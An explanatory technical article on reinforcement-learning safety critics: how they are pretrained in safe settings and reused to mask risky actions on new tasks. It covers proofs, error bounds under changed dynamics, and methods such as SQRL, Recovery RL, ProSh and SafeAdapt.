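# Pretraining safety Q-functions in safe settings and transferring them to new tasks

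## What a safety Q-function predicts and how it is reused

A safety Q-function, or safety critic, is a learned function that estimates how likely an action in a given situation is to lead to a later failure, such as a robot falling or dropping an object. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers train the critic where failures do little harm, for instance in a simulator, and then use it to restrict which actions a program may try while it learns a new task. They do not yet know how accurate the critic's estimates remain in the new setting.

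In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that makes decisions in an environment. At each step it observes a state (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds) and picks an action (a set of motor torques). The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and action. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The agent usually starts without knowing the dynamics, so it has to explore by trying actions whose outcomes it cannot foresee.

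Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that an agent needs many examples of unsafe behaviour before it can recognise danger. However, every example it generates for itself is a failure it needed to avoid. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe the simplest version of this problem, called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. The agent has no way to tell them apart, so it can only guess. Any guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption or knowledge from elsewhere.

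A pretrained critic is one way to supply that knowledge. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), who introduced the method SQRL in *Learning to be Safe*, suggest getting the knowledge from a simulator, sessions with a human present, a robot moving slowly, or recorded accidents. Any of these can serve as the pretraining setting, where failures are tolerable. The agent then learns a new task, called the target task, where failures are harmful.

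### The recursion

The idea of a separate function for danger is older than SQRL. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005), Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high, where the reward is the plant's yield. Subtracting a large penalty from the reward for an explosion would not tell the designer how probable an explosion was, and they thought it inappropriate to express the value of human lives in units of yield. They instead defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, and learned it alongside the reward.

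The modern form starts from a failure indicator I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failed state and 0 otherwise. The critic Q then satisfies

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state given by the dynamics, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and E is the average over both. If the agent has already failed, the value is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the average value one step later. The factor 1 − I(s) ends the count at the first failure. Without it, a robot lying on the floor would be counted as a new failure at every step.

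The safety discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the critic gives the probability of a future failure, as *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) notes. With γ below 1, distant failures count for less. Murphy's overview interprets a discount as a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the interaction stops.

Suppose that an action causes a failure at the next step with probability 0.1, and otherwise leads to a state where the critic's value is 0.05. With γ = 0.9,

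Q = 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.13

The designer also sets a risk threshold, the critic value above which the agent must refuse an action. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent refuses this action.

In practice the critic is a neural network trained on recorded transitions (state, action, next state, failed or not) to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the recursion. Training raises the predicted risk first for the states just before a fall, then for the states before those. A simple classifier of failed states could detect a fall, but not the stumble three steps earlier.

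### What the number depends on

The value 0.13 depends on more than the action. The 10% chance of immediate failure comes from the dynamics and the definition of failure, and the 0.05 assumes the agent follows one particular policy afterwards. Because the recursion doesn't include reward, we can hope the Q-function will transfer to new tasks. A robot that must walk to the door instead of the window has the same legs and the same floor, and falling still counts as failure.

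The critic's value still depends on reward indirectly, through the policy. Policies are trained to earn reward, so a new reward produces a new policy, which changes the critic's value. The same action can therefore get different values even when the physics is unchanged. If a hastier policy follows the action, so that the surviving state has a value of 0.30 instead of 0.05, the result is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30) = 0.33. If the policy never fails after the first step, the result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the action passes the threshold.

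So the designer has to choose which policy the critic evaluates. Srinivasan and colleagues argue against training on all of the agent's past data, because the early data come from a nearly random policy. A cautious action then looks dangerous only because reckless ones tended to follow it. Their critic evaluates a policy that the critic already restricts. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) makes the critics less dependent on the task by training them to evaluate a separate safety policy that never receives the goal as an input.

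Another option is to define the Q-function for the best possible policy, by replacing the average over a′ with the lowest value over all available actions. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares the two definitions and states that every state that is safe enough under some policy is also safe enough under the best policy from that state. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) states the same inclusion for worst-case disturbances. A critic tied to an ordinary policy will therefore rule out some actions that a more skilful policy could survive. The best-case value, however, is only correct if something carries out the best policy when trouble starts, which is the role of the backup policy in RECREG.

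### What can change between pretraining and target

The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a simulated running robot to list what may differ between two settings, including the reward, the physics and the robot's starting posture. For a safety critic, it helps to sort these differences by the part of the recursion they affect.

If only the task's reward or goal changes, only the next action a′ changes. The old value is still right for the old policy, and its error for the new policy depends on how differently that policy behaves.

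New dynamics change the next state, s′. Luo and colleagues observe that the failed states stay the same, but the behaviour that leads to them may be very different. Their examples are a battery losing voltage and a joint wearing out. Such changes often do not show in the state, so the critic receives the same input as before even though the correct output is different.

Changing the definition of failure changes the failure indicator I itself. Suppose a critic was trained to predict falls, but the target task also counts touching a shelf as a failure. With policy and physics held fixed, adding kinds of failure can only raise the true value, so the old critic now understates the risk. Removing a kind of failure has a milder effect, because it leaves the critic too cautious. SQRL and MESA avoid this problem by using the same failure indicator throughout.

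The last kind of change is in the observations or the robot's body. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) treats tasks that differ only in their observations as a separate class. A new camera angle, for example, changes the critic's input but not the risks. Transfer to a new body is harder still. One experiment in *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pairs a three-link robot arm with a four-link one. Their states and actions differ in size, so a critic for the first arm cannot take the second arm's data as input until both are mapped into common features.

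### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the pretraining data include the states and actions that the agent meets on the target task. It matters under all of these changes because a neural network returns a number for any input, and the number alone doesn't show whether it is a well-founded estimate or a guess. The safety argument for SQRL assumes that the pretraining data cover whatever comes up later. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which concerns transfer in general, makes a related assumption about physics, that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source.

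A safety critic's training data can have poor coverage even when the environment has not changed. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) worked with a robot arm that had to pick up a bag without spilling its contents. Such a critic is usually trained on data from a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The critic then has almost no basis for judging what happens when the task policy, which learns to earn the reward, drags the bag along the table. To fix this, they added data from the task policy.

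*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) conflicts with the earlier advice about which policy's future to predict. It learns its safety model from all of the agent's experience, so that the model doesn't overfit to the narrow region one policy visits. The model covers more situations as a result, but it is also more pessimistic, which Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Neither choice is clearly right in general, and much depends on how recklessly the agent behaved when the early data were collected.

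### Three ways to reuse the critic

The simplest way to reuse a pretrained safety critic is to freeze it. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues do this, training only the goal-seeking policy on the target task. Freezing prevents the critic from forgetting what it learned, but also from correcting its mistakes. For example, if it gives a dangerous action a value of 0.02, that value stays the same no matter how many times the agent falls.

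A fine-tuned critic restricts the agent from the first step on the target task but keeps learning from new data. Recovery RL updates its critic after every transition. Luo and colleagues expect their critic to start out too pessimistic, because its pretraining data consist largely of failures, and to become less so as it adjusts to the task policy. Correcting a critic that underestimates danger is riskier, because raising its values takes evidence of danger, which on the target task often means a failure.

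The pretrained critic's parameters can also serve only to initialise a new critic, which trains on target data before anyone relies on it. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes this practice for ordinary value functions. MESA initialises its critic this way, then fine-tunes it on a target dataset 10 to 100 times smaller than the pretraining datasets before using it to restrict the agent. Starting from pretrained parameters does not always help, though. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) transferred policies, not critics, and found that the benefit depended strongly on the environment and the algorithm.

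### Three ways to act on its number

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, divides a safety filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention, which replaces unsafe commands. The critic is a monitor, so a designer still has to choose how to intervene when it outputs a high value.

Masking prevents the agent from choosing any action whose critic value exceeds the risk threshold. The critic must therefore be accurate for many actions in each state, including ones that no sensible policy would pick. Masking also needs a rule for states where every action exceeds the threshold. In those states, SQRL takes the action with the lowest critic value.

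A penalty instead changes the objective that the policy is trained to maximise. SQRL adds the term ν(ε − Q(s,a)), where ε is the risk threshold and ν is an adjustable weight. The policy gradually learns to prefer low-risk actions, but the penalty does not block any action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) classify methods as soft-constrained if they put safety only in the objective, and note that such methods can be unsafe during training, especially at the start. SQRL uses the penalty alongside masking to discourage the policy from proposing actions that the mask would remove.

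In a handover, a second policy takes control. In Recovery RL, the task policy proposes an action, and if that action's value is above the threshold, a recovery policy acts instead and tries to bring the agent back to safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues relabel the record with the proposed action before the task policy learns from it. If the task policy learned from the recovery policy's action instead, it would never connect its own bad proposal with the outcome and might keep making it.

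To decide on a handover, the critic only has to be right about one proposed action at a time. But the recovery policy learns by minimising the same critic's value, so a single error can both let a dangerous action through and cause the recovery to fail. Rao and colleagues describe safety filters learned beforehand without regard to the task as a dominant approach, but object that such a filter steps in only near the boundary of the safe region, which makes the motion jittery if the task policy keeps pushing outwards. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe actions worked best on average across five learning algorithms, on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. However, their safety check used a known model of the system, so the comparison leaves out the errors of a learned critic.

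### What each kind of study can show

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) proves that, with high probability, an agent commits no constraint violations during learning if it knows a strictly safe policy and that policy's safety cost in advance. A trained network, however, may not satisfy a theorem's assumptions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves a bound on the probability of failure, but its experiments still produced failures with the threshold set to 0. These were mainly caused by the network's error early in training, which the theory could not precisely account for.

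Simulated experiments with a new task can measure such errors. The experimenter keeps the physics fixed, runs the same task many times with and without the critic, and counts the failures. Simulations with new physics test tolerance only to the changes the experimenter chose, such as more friction or a longer pole. In a curriculum, where the agent practises on easier tasks first, the policy usually gains experience along with the critic, so a further comparison is needed to tell which of the two prevented the failures.

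Studies with recorded failures can show whether a useful critic can be learned from past accidents. They cover only what those accidents included, and where people label the failures, labeling mistakes carry over into the indicator I.

Only tests on physical robots give direct evidence about real friction, delays and camera noise, but they involve few trials because each failure can cause damage. Thirty trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

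## What can be proved about a reused critic

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, a pretrained critic keeps an agent safe for the whole time it learns a new task. The agent masks every action whose critic value reaches the risk threshold ε. The theorem states that every policy the agent passes through on the target task then has a discounted failure probability below ε, including the clumsy early ones. The assumptions are:

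1. After pretraining, the critic gives the exact discounted failure probability for every state and action that the agent has experienced.
2. If an action can lead directly to a failed state, it does so with a probability greater than ε.
3. In every state that is not a failure, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another such state.
4. The pretraining data cover all the states and actions that the agent meets on the target task.

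Srinivasan and colleagues make these assumptions for the analysis only, and do not claim that their experiments satisfy them.

### The proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a masked policy had a discounted failure probability of ε or more. In some state, then, the policy must take an action that can lead directly to failure. By assumption, any such action fails with probability greater than ε. An exact critic would give the action a value above ε and the mask would remove it, so the policy could not have taken it.

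The last step contains a small error. The critic multiplies the chance of failing at the next step by the safety discount γ, so γ times that probability has to exceed ε. With SQRL's default settings, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, an action that fails at once with probability 0.12 satisfies the assumption, but its critic value can be as low as 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, in which case the mask allows it. Assuming that direct failures have a probability above ε/γ, which is 0.143 here, fixes the error.

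The assumption itself is harder to defend. The proof needs it because small risks add up. Suppose the pretrained policy never falls, and that a shortcut across a wet patch brings a 5% chance of falling. The shortcut's critic value is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, which is correct if the careful pretrained policy takes over afterwards. But a new policy rewarded for speed may take such a shortcut at every step. The mask permits it each time, and after 20 steps the probability that the robot has fallen is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Even the discounted failure probability, which gives late falls little weight, is 0.104 if the robot continues this way, just above the threshold. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that 5% risks do not occur, which is plainly unrealistic for a walking robot.

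Recomputing the critic exactly for each new policy would make the assumption unnecessary. A policy's failure probability is the average value of the actions it takes, so if all those values are below ε, the failure probability is too. But the guarantee would then come from the new critic, and learning that critic requires the experience on the target task that the old one was supposed to make safe.

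*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) changes the rule to deal with small risks. The agent compares an action's critic value with the risk of following a backup policy from the same state, and may take the action only if it is no riskier. The action's advantage is its critic value minus the backup policy's risk. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity, shows that the new policy's total risk equals the backup policy's total risk plus the discounted sum of the advantages of all the actions taken. If none of the advantages is positive, the new policy is therefore at least as safe as the backup. In the example, the shortcut has a value of 0.035 and the careful policy has a value of 0, so the agent rejects the shortcut. Under this rule, the agent can never accept a little extra risk for a large reward.

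Momentum can break the assumption that a safe action always exists. A car one cell from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, so its state counts as safe, but every action leads to a crash. Even where the assumption holds, it may be too weak to help, because an action with a 1% chance of survival satisfies it, and any sensible mask would remove that action. The method needs an action with a value below ε in every state the agent reaches, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their proof.

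### When the dynamics change

The most serious limitation for transfer comes from the definition of "exact". Srinivasan and colleagues define the true failure probability using next states from the pretraining dynamics, but their theorem is about the target task, which can have different dynamics under their problem statement.

Suppose a car needs three cells to stop on a dry road and five on ice. It is pretrained on the dry road, where braking four cells from an obstacle always works, so the exact critic gives that action a value of 0. On ice the same action ends in a collision, but unless the state includes the road surface, the critic receives the same input and still returns 0. It is still exact in the theorem's sense. Coverage can also hold, since the pretraining data may contain thousands of stops from this distance, and collecting more would not change the value. The proof fails at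 the step from a likely crash on the target task to a high critic value.

Ice is a drastic change, so it is worth asking how wrong the critic can be after a slight one. Keep the policy and the failure indicator fixed. Let P be the pretraining dynamics and P′ the target dynamics, and suppose that for every state and action their next-state distributions differ by at most δ in total variation. This means that P and P′ never disagree by more than δ about the probability of any set of next states. Let Q be the exact critic under P and Q′ the exact critic under P′, and let V and V′ be their averages over the policy's actions in a state. For any state that is not a failure,

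Q(s,a) − Q′(s,a) = γ (E_P[V(s′)] − E_P′[V′(s′)])

Adding and subtracting E_P′[V(s′)] splits the right-hand side in two:

γ (E_P[V(s′)] − E_P′[V(s′)]) + γ E_P′[V(s′) − V′(s′)]

The first part is at most γδ, because V lies between 0 and 1. The second is at most γD, where D is the largest difference between Q and Q′ anywhere. So D ≤ γδ + γD, which gives

D ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)

Researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a general version in a similar way, by adding up discounted one-step errors.

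With δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.7, the critic can be wrong by at most 0.047, so a designer who wants to keep the true value below 0.1 can refuse every action the critic estimates above 0.053. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 1.98, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

Part of that looseness comes from the derivation. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives a tight bound that grows sublinearly with the error in the dynamics. For a failure probability, we can derive a similar bound by running both systems side by side from the same state, so that at each step they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. Summing the discounted probabilities that they first diverge at each step gives γδ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)), or 0.66 for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02. No smaller bound holds without further assumptions, because some cases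 reach this one exactly. If a robot never falls on the pretraining floor but has a 2% chance of falling at every step on the target floor, the old critic gives 0 and the correct value equals the bound of 0.66.

Total variation can also be large when the physical difference is small. If a deterministic simulator puts the car at 4.00 metres and the real car is at 4.01, the two distributions do not overlap, and δ is 1. Assuming instead that the critic's value changes little between neighbouring positions fails at the edge of the braking distance, where the value jumps from safe to doomed and the critic matters most. The designer also has to know δ, or an upper limit on it, before using the bound. The transfer guarantees in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) have the same requirement.

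### The price of a low discount

A low safety discount makes the critic less sensitive to new dynamics, but only because it reduces the weight of distant failures. An action that leads to certain failure in k steps has a critic value of γᵏ. With γ = 0.7, an action that leads to certain failure in seven steps has a value of 0.7⁷ = 0.082, so a mask with a threshold of 0.1 permits it. With γ = 0.99, the same mask permits such an action only if the failure is about 230 or more steps away.

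| Safety discount γ | Largest error for δ = 0.02, simple bound | Largest error, tighter bound | Mask at 0.1 permits a certain failure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 7 steps away |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 22 steps away |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.66 | 230 steps away |

Seven steps may be enough for a robot that can catch its balance in three, but not for a loaded truck that needs ten to stop. At the last point where the truck could still brake in time, the critic value is only 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028. The value doesn't exceed 0.1 until six steps before the crash, when the mask can no longer prevent it.

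Lowering the threshold does not solve this problem. To refuse a certain failure ten steps away, the threshold would have to be below 0.028, but a 2% change in dynamics can shift the values by 0.047. Discounting also affects how to read the SQRL theorem. A policy that is certain to fail in seven steps still has a discounted failure probability below 0.1, so meeting that bound does not mean that nine episodes out of ten are safe. Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 by default, including for a walking robot whose episodes last up to 500 steps.

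### A perfect filter costs no reward

A mask could keep an agent perfectly safe by preventing it from doing anything useful. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that restricting an agent doesn't lower the reward it can eventually earn if the filter is good enough.

They require that, with probability 1, the agent never fails. Their safe set is the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever without failure. The car one cell from the wall is outside this set, so momentum is no longer a problem as long as every episode starts inside it. A perfect filter replaces any action that might take the agent out of the safe set with one that keeps it inside, and leaves all other actions unchanged.

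Under such a filter, the agent stays safe throughout training no matter what it proposes, because every step starts and ends in the safe set. The environment and the filter together behave like an ordinary environment with fixed dynamics, so an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges here, subject to its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. The filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones, so the agent has the same options as one that chooses among the safe actions from the start, and the best reward it can reach is the same.

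Oh and colleagues point out that a designer needs to compute the filter only once and can then train any number of task policies with it, as long as the dynamics and the set of failed states stay the same.

If those do change, the filter can be too strict or too lax. A filter learned on ice is too strict for a dry road because it makes the car brake earlier than necessary. The car stays safe as long as the filter always leaves some action available, but it can't learn the fastest safe policy, however long it trains. A filter learned on a dry road is too lax on ice and lets the car leave the safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy is guaranteed to avoid failure from outside that set, so a late intervention may not save the car.

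Their experiments show how much safety depends on the accuracy of the filter. They trained a simulated two-wheeled car to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything, using one of two filters. The first compared a learned safety value with a threshold, much as a safety critic does. It led to fewer violations than two standard algorithms, but did not prevent them all. The second simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop. With this filter, there were no violations in five runs of each task. However, it requires an accurate simulator of the target, which a designer lacks when the dynamics have changed.

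Oh and colleagues also tuned the learned filter's threshold by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations. Nobody can tune it that way on a target task where violations do real damage.

The theorem also requires that the safe set not be empty. If a gust of wind could knock the robot over in every state, even with a tiny probability, the set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

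### Keeping a budget of risk

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) treats some risk as unavoidable and tracks it. The agent starts with a budget, the expected discounted cost it may still incur. The cost might be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A backup critic estimates the lowest future cost any policy could achieve after each action.

At each step, the agent proposes probabilities for several actions, along with a share of the budget for each. If the proposal would exceed the budget on average, ProSh mixes in the action that the backup critic rates safest until the average is within budget. The remaining budget then becomes part of the state for the next step. This also addresses the problem of small risks, because an agent with a budget of 0.1 that keeps taking the 5% shortcut uses up its budget and has to stop.

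A budget can also allow actions that a mask would block. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a small example with a cost limit of 0.5, in which the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. A mask would block the costly action, so the agent would lose the reward from it.

Their safety theorem has no requirement that the critic be exact. If the backup critic is wrong by at most Δ for every state and action, and the starting budget is no smaller than the critic's own estimate of the lowest achievable cost, then

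expected discounted cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

The extra term is the safety slack. For an error of Δ = 0.01, the slack is 0.067 at γ = 0.7 and 2 at γ = 0.99. Keeping the slack under 0.05 at γ = 0.99 would require a critic accurate to within 0.00025 everywhere, which is hard to achieve with a neural network.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mention that the backup critic can be computed in advance, so it could come from a pretraining setting. Any change in dynamics then adds to Δ. The earlier bound holds for every policy, including the best one, so a backup critic that was perfect in pretraining may be off by 0.047 when δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.7. The slack is then 2 × 0.047 / 0.3 = 0.31, so a 2% change in the dynamics could turn a budget of 0.1 into an actual cost of 0.41. This is the worst case, and typical behaviour may be much better. In six simulated environments, where the critic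 learned alongside the agent and the physics stayed the same, ProSh exceeded its cost limit only occasionally and by small amounts. The proof that the budget does not reduce reward covers only environments without randomness, so it is narrower than the safety result.

### Learning the environment instead of a critic

A safety critic estimates the risk of only one kind of failure, so it cannot be converted if the definition of failure changes. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, transfer a model of the dynamics instead. Their agent explores once, without any reward, while obeying a cost limit. Without exploring further, it can then take any reward and a new cost limit, even one on a different kind of cost, and compute a near-optimal policy that obeys the new limit.

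Exploration starts from a baseline policy whose cost is below the limit by a margin κ. The agent uses its data to estimate the dynamics and to compute an upper bound on the model's error for each policy. It considers a policy safe to try only if the policy's estimated cost plus this bound is within the limit. It runs the safe policy with the largest bound, updates the model, and repeats until the largest bound among the safe policies is small.

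The new task may require a policy that the old limit never allowed the agent to try. The proof handles this by mixing policies. For example, the agent could follow an untested policy in one episode out of ten, chosen at random, and the baseline in the others. This mixture may stay within the limit even if the untested policy alone would not. Huang and colleagues construct their uncertainty measure so that the uncertainty about the untested policy is at most ten times the uncertainty about the mixture. The agent therefore learns enough about a forbidden policy by following it only in occasional episodes.

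A policy is "safe" here if its expected cost over an episode stays within the limit, so a single episode can still include a failure. The small doses count as safe because they are rare.

The guarantee requires a safe baseline policy known in advance, which Huang and colleagues suggest taking from a controller already in use or from imitating experts. The dynamics must also stay the same between exploration and planning. If a car learned its dynamics model and critic on a dry road, both would be equally misleading on ice.

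The amount of data may be a larger obstacle in practice. For an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of exploration episodes needed to keep the error in the final reward below η grows roughly as HS²A/η², with further factors that increase as the safety margins shrink. This matches the best known rate without safety constraints, which explains the claim in the paper's title. But for 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 100 billion episodes. This is an upper bound, so an agent may need far fewer. Huang and colleagues also give a version that depends on the number of hidden features instead of the number of states, but it assumes that the true dynamics belong to a known class of models. Neither version comes close to covering a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings.

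### Preserving safety on the old task

All of these guarantees concern the task the agent is about to learn. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses the old task. A policy that learns something new can forget what it learned before, including how to stay safe, which matters if the robot returns to its earlier work.

SafeAdapt has no critic and instead requires a function that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The method uses these labels to list every state of the old task in which some action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there. It then computes a box around the policy network's parameters such that every network inside the box picks a safe action in every listed state. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that after each update the method moves any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

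To check whole ranges of parameters at once, the method needs a smooth condition that implies safety. One such condition is that the probabilities of a state's m safe actions add up to more than m/(m + 1). Their average is then above 1/(m + 1), so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(m + 1). The unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the condition requires the safe actions to have a combined probability above two thirds.

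Anisimov and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, including one where the agent crosses a frozen lake and the holes in the ice are in different places in the old and new tasks. After ordinary training on the new task, an average of 10% of episodes on the old lake were safe across 10 runs. A standard method for reducing forgetting raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. All three methods solved the new task every time on this small lake, although SafeAdapt did slightly worse on a larger one.

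The certificate does not cover the new holes, since the labels describe the old ones. It also holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action. During training the agent picks actions at random to explore, so it may well fall while it learns. The theorem also does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that can do the new task. The method has to list every dangerous state, so it is restricted to finite environments. Each dangerous state must also have a safe way out, which is true in a grid world without momentum but not for a moving car.

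### From a theorem to a trained network

Several of these theorems require an exact critic or filter, and the ProSh theorem needs a known limit on its error. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to show that a perfect filter would not reduce reward, but state that this result is no guarantee for the controller they deploy. A discount below 1 can change the value that the critic learns, and the network only approximates even that value, so they call the trained critic a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. Their evidence that it works is a measured safety rate of 99.95% in one simulated walking task.

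SQRL has a similar gap. Its theorem concerns a critic for the masked policy, but Srinivasan and colleagues computed the training targets with actions from the unmasked policy, because the critic otherwise rejected too many safe actions early on. Even with unlimited data, their critic would learn a different function from the one in the theorem.

Testing cannot easily establish Δ, because Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, and a test samples only some of them. A critic with an average error of 0.001 may still be wrong by 0.5 in one narrow region. The task policy is also likely to find such regions. If the critic underestimates the risk of a high-reward action, the mask allows it and training pushes the policy towards it. If the dynamics change, the designer would have to measure the error on the target task, where finding a mistake may mean crashing.

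A designer can use proofs to work out how quickly a small error grows and which changes between tasks are harmless if the critic is accurate, but needs experiments to test whether a particular network is accurate enough.

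## The 2020 method SQRL and its transfer experiments

SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning) pretrains a safety critic on an easy task, then uses it to restrict the agent while fine-tuning on a harder one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems: steering a point past lava, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robot hand.

### Pretraining

The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that gives the policy extra reward for varying its actions. This variety is useful because training the critic requires examples of many kinds of action, including dangerous ones. A policy that settled early on one safe behavior would produce very few. SAC can also learn from old data stored in a large buffer.

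The critic trains on a separate, smaller buffer that holds only recent episodes. Pretraining repeats three steps:

1. The policy trains on the large buffer for a fixed number of updates.
2. The agent runs several episodes with the latest policy, masking its actions with the current critic, and adds them to the small buffer.
3. The critic trains on the small buffer.

In step 2 the agent looks for actions whose critic value is just below the risk threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, an action valued at 0.09 is a good test of the critic. If it leads to more falls than predicted, the critic raises its value and the mask removes it next time. An action valued at 0.001 would probably just confirm the prediction.

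This way of sampling corrects underestimates of danger better than overestimates. If the critic gives a dangerous action a value of 0.09, the agent tries it and falls, and the critic learns from the fall. But if the critic gives a harmless action a value of 0.3, the mask removes it, and the agent doesn't try it unless every other action has an even higher value. The network may still correct the value by generalising from similar actions, but some excess caution can easily remain after pretraining.

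The designer also tunes the risk threshold and the safety discount in this phase by trying different values. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that doing this on the target task would be unsafe.

### Pessimism from old data

The small buffer excludes data from early, reckless policies, which would make the critic overestimate the risk of failure, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a robot falls after a long stride 60% of the time early in training, when its policy is nearly random, and 2% of the time later, when its policy is competent. If half the data come from each period, the average is 31%, so a mask with a threshold of 0.1 blocks the stride even though the risk under the current policy is well below the threshold.

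The failures have to stay in the training data because the critic has no other examples of danger to learn from. So the agent still explores widely, but only among the actions the mask allows.

The exception is the training targets, which Srinivasan and colleagues computed with next actions from the unmasked policy, to make the critic less pessimistic early on.

With ordinary masking, this change makes the critic more pessimistic, so it is not obvious why it would help. Suppose the policy is equally likely to pick two next actions, with critic values of 0.02 and 0.30. The mask would remove the second, so the masked policy's average is 0.02 and the preceding action gets a value of 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. The unmasked average is 0.16, which gives the preceding action a value of 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.112. This is above the threshold, so the agent must reject that action because of a later mistake that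 the mask would have prevented.

One possible explanation is the search for risky actions during pretraining. If the masked policy always picks actions valued just below 0.1, its average value is close to 0.1 in every state, even where an ordinary policy would average 0.03. Drawing the next action from the unmasked policy would then lower the targets. Srinivasan and colleagues do not compare the two versions, so this is a guess.

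### Learning the target task

The policy for the target task starts as a copy of the pretrained policy. At each step the agent samples candidate actions from this policy and removes those with critic values above the threshold. It then picks one of the remaining candidates at random, weighted by their probability under the policy. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest critic value. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot and kept it from earning much more reward in that episode.

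The random pick probably makes the agent less adventurous than the masking formula implies. Suppose the policy gives two safe actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With many candidates, the sample already contains them in about that proportion. Weighting them by their probabilities a second time gives 0.64 to 0.04, so the agent picks the likelier action 94% of the time. Choosing uniformly among the surviving candidates would match the formula. (The paper gives the weights as log probabilities, which cannot be literally right because these can be negative.)

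Meanwhile, the policy trains to maximise

r(s,a) + entropy bonus + ν(ε − Q(s,ã))

The entropy bonus is SAC's reward for varied actions, and the last term is the penalty introduced earlier. The reward r comes from a, the action the agent took after masking. The safety term instead uses ã, an action drawn from the unmasked policy in the same state, because a has normally passed the mask already and would leave almost nothing to correct.

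The weight ν is a Lagrange multiplier, meaning that it adjusts itself according to how well the policy meets the constraint. With a step size λ, the update is

ν ← ν + λ(Q(s,ã) − ε)

If the policy's proposals have an average value of 0.16 and the threshold is 0.1, ν rises by 0.06λ per update and the penalty increases. If the average drops to 0.04, ν falls by the same amount, and reward counts for more in the policy's objective.

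### Whether the critic keeps learning

SQRL's published fine-tuning algorithm updates the policy, the entropy weight and ν at every step, but takes the critic as an input and keeps it frozen.

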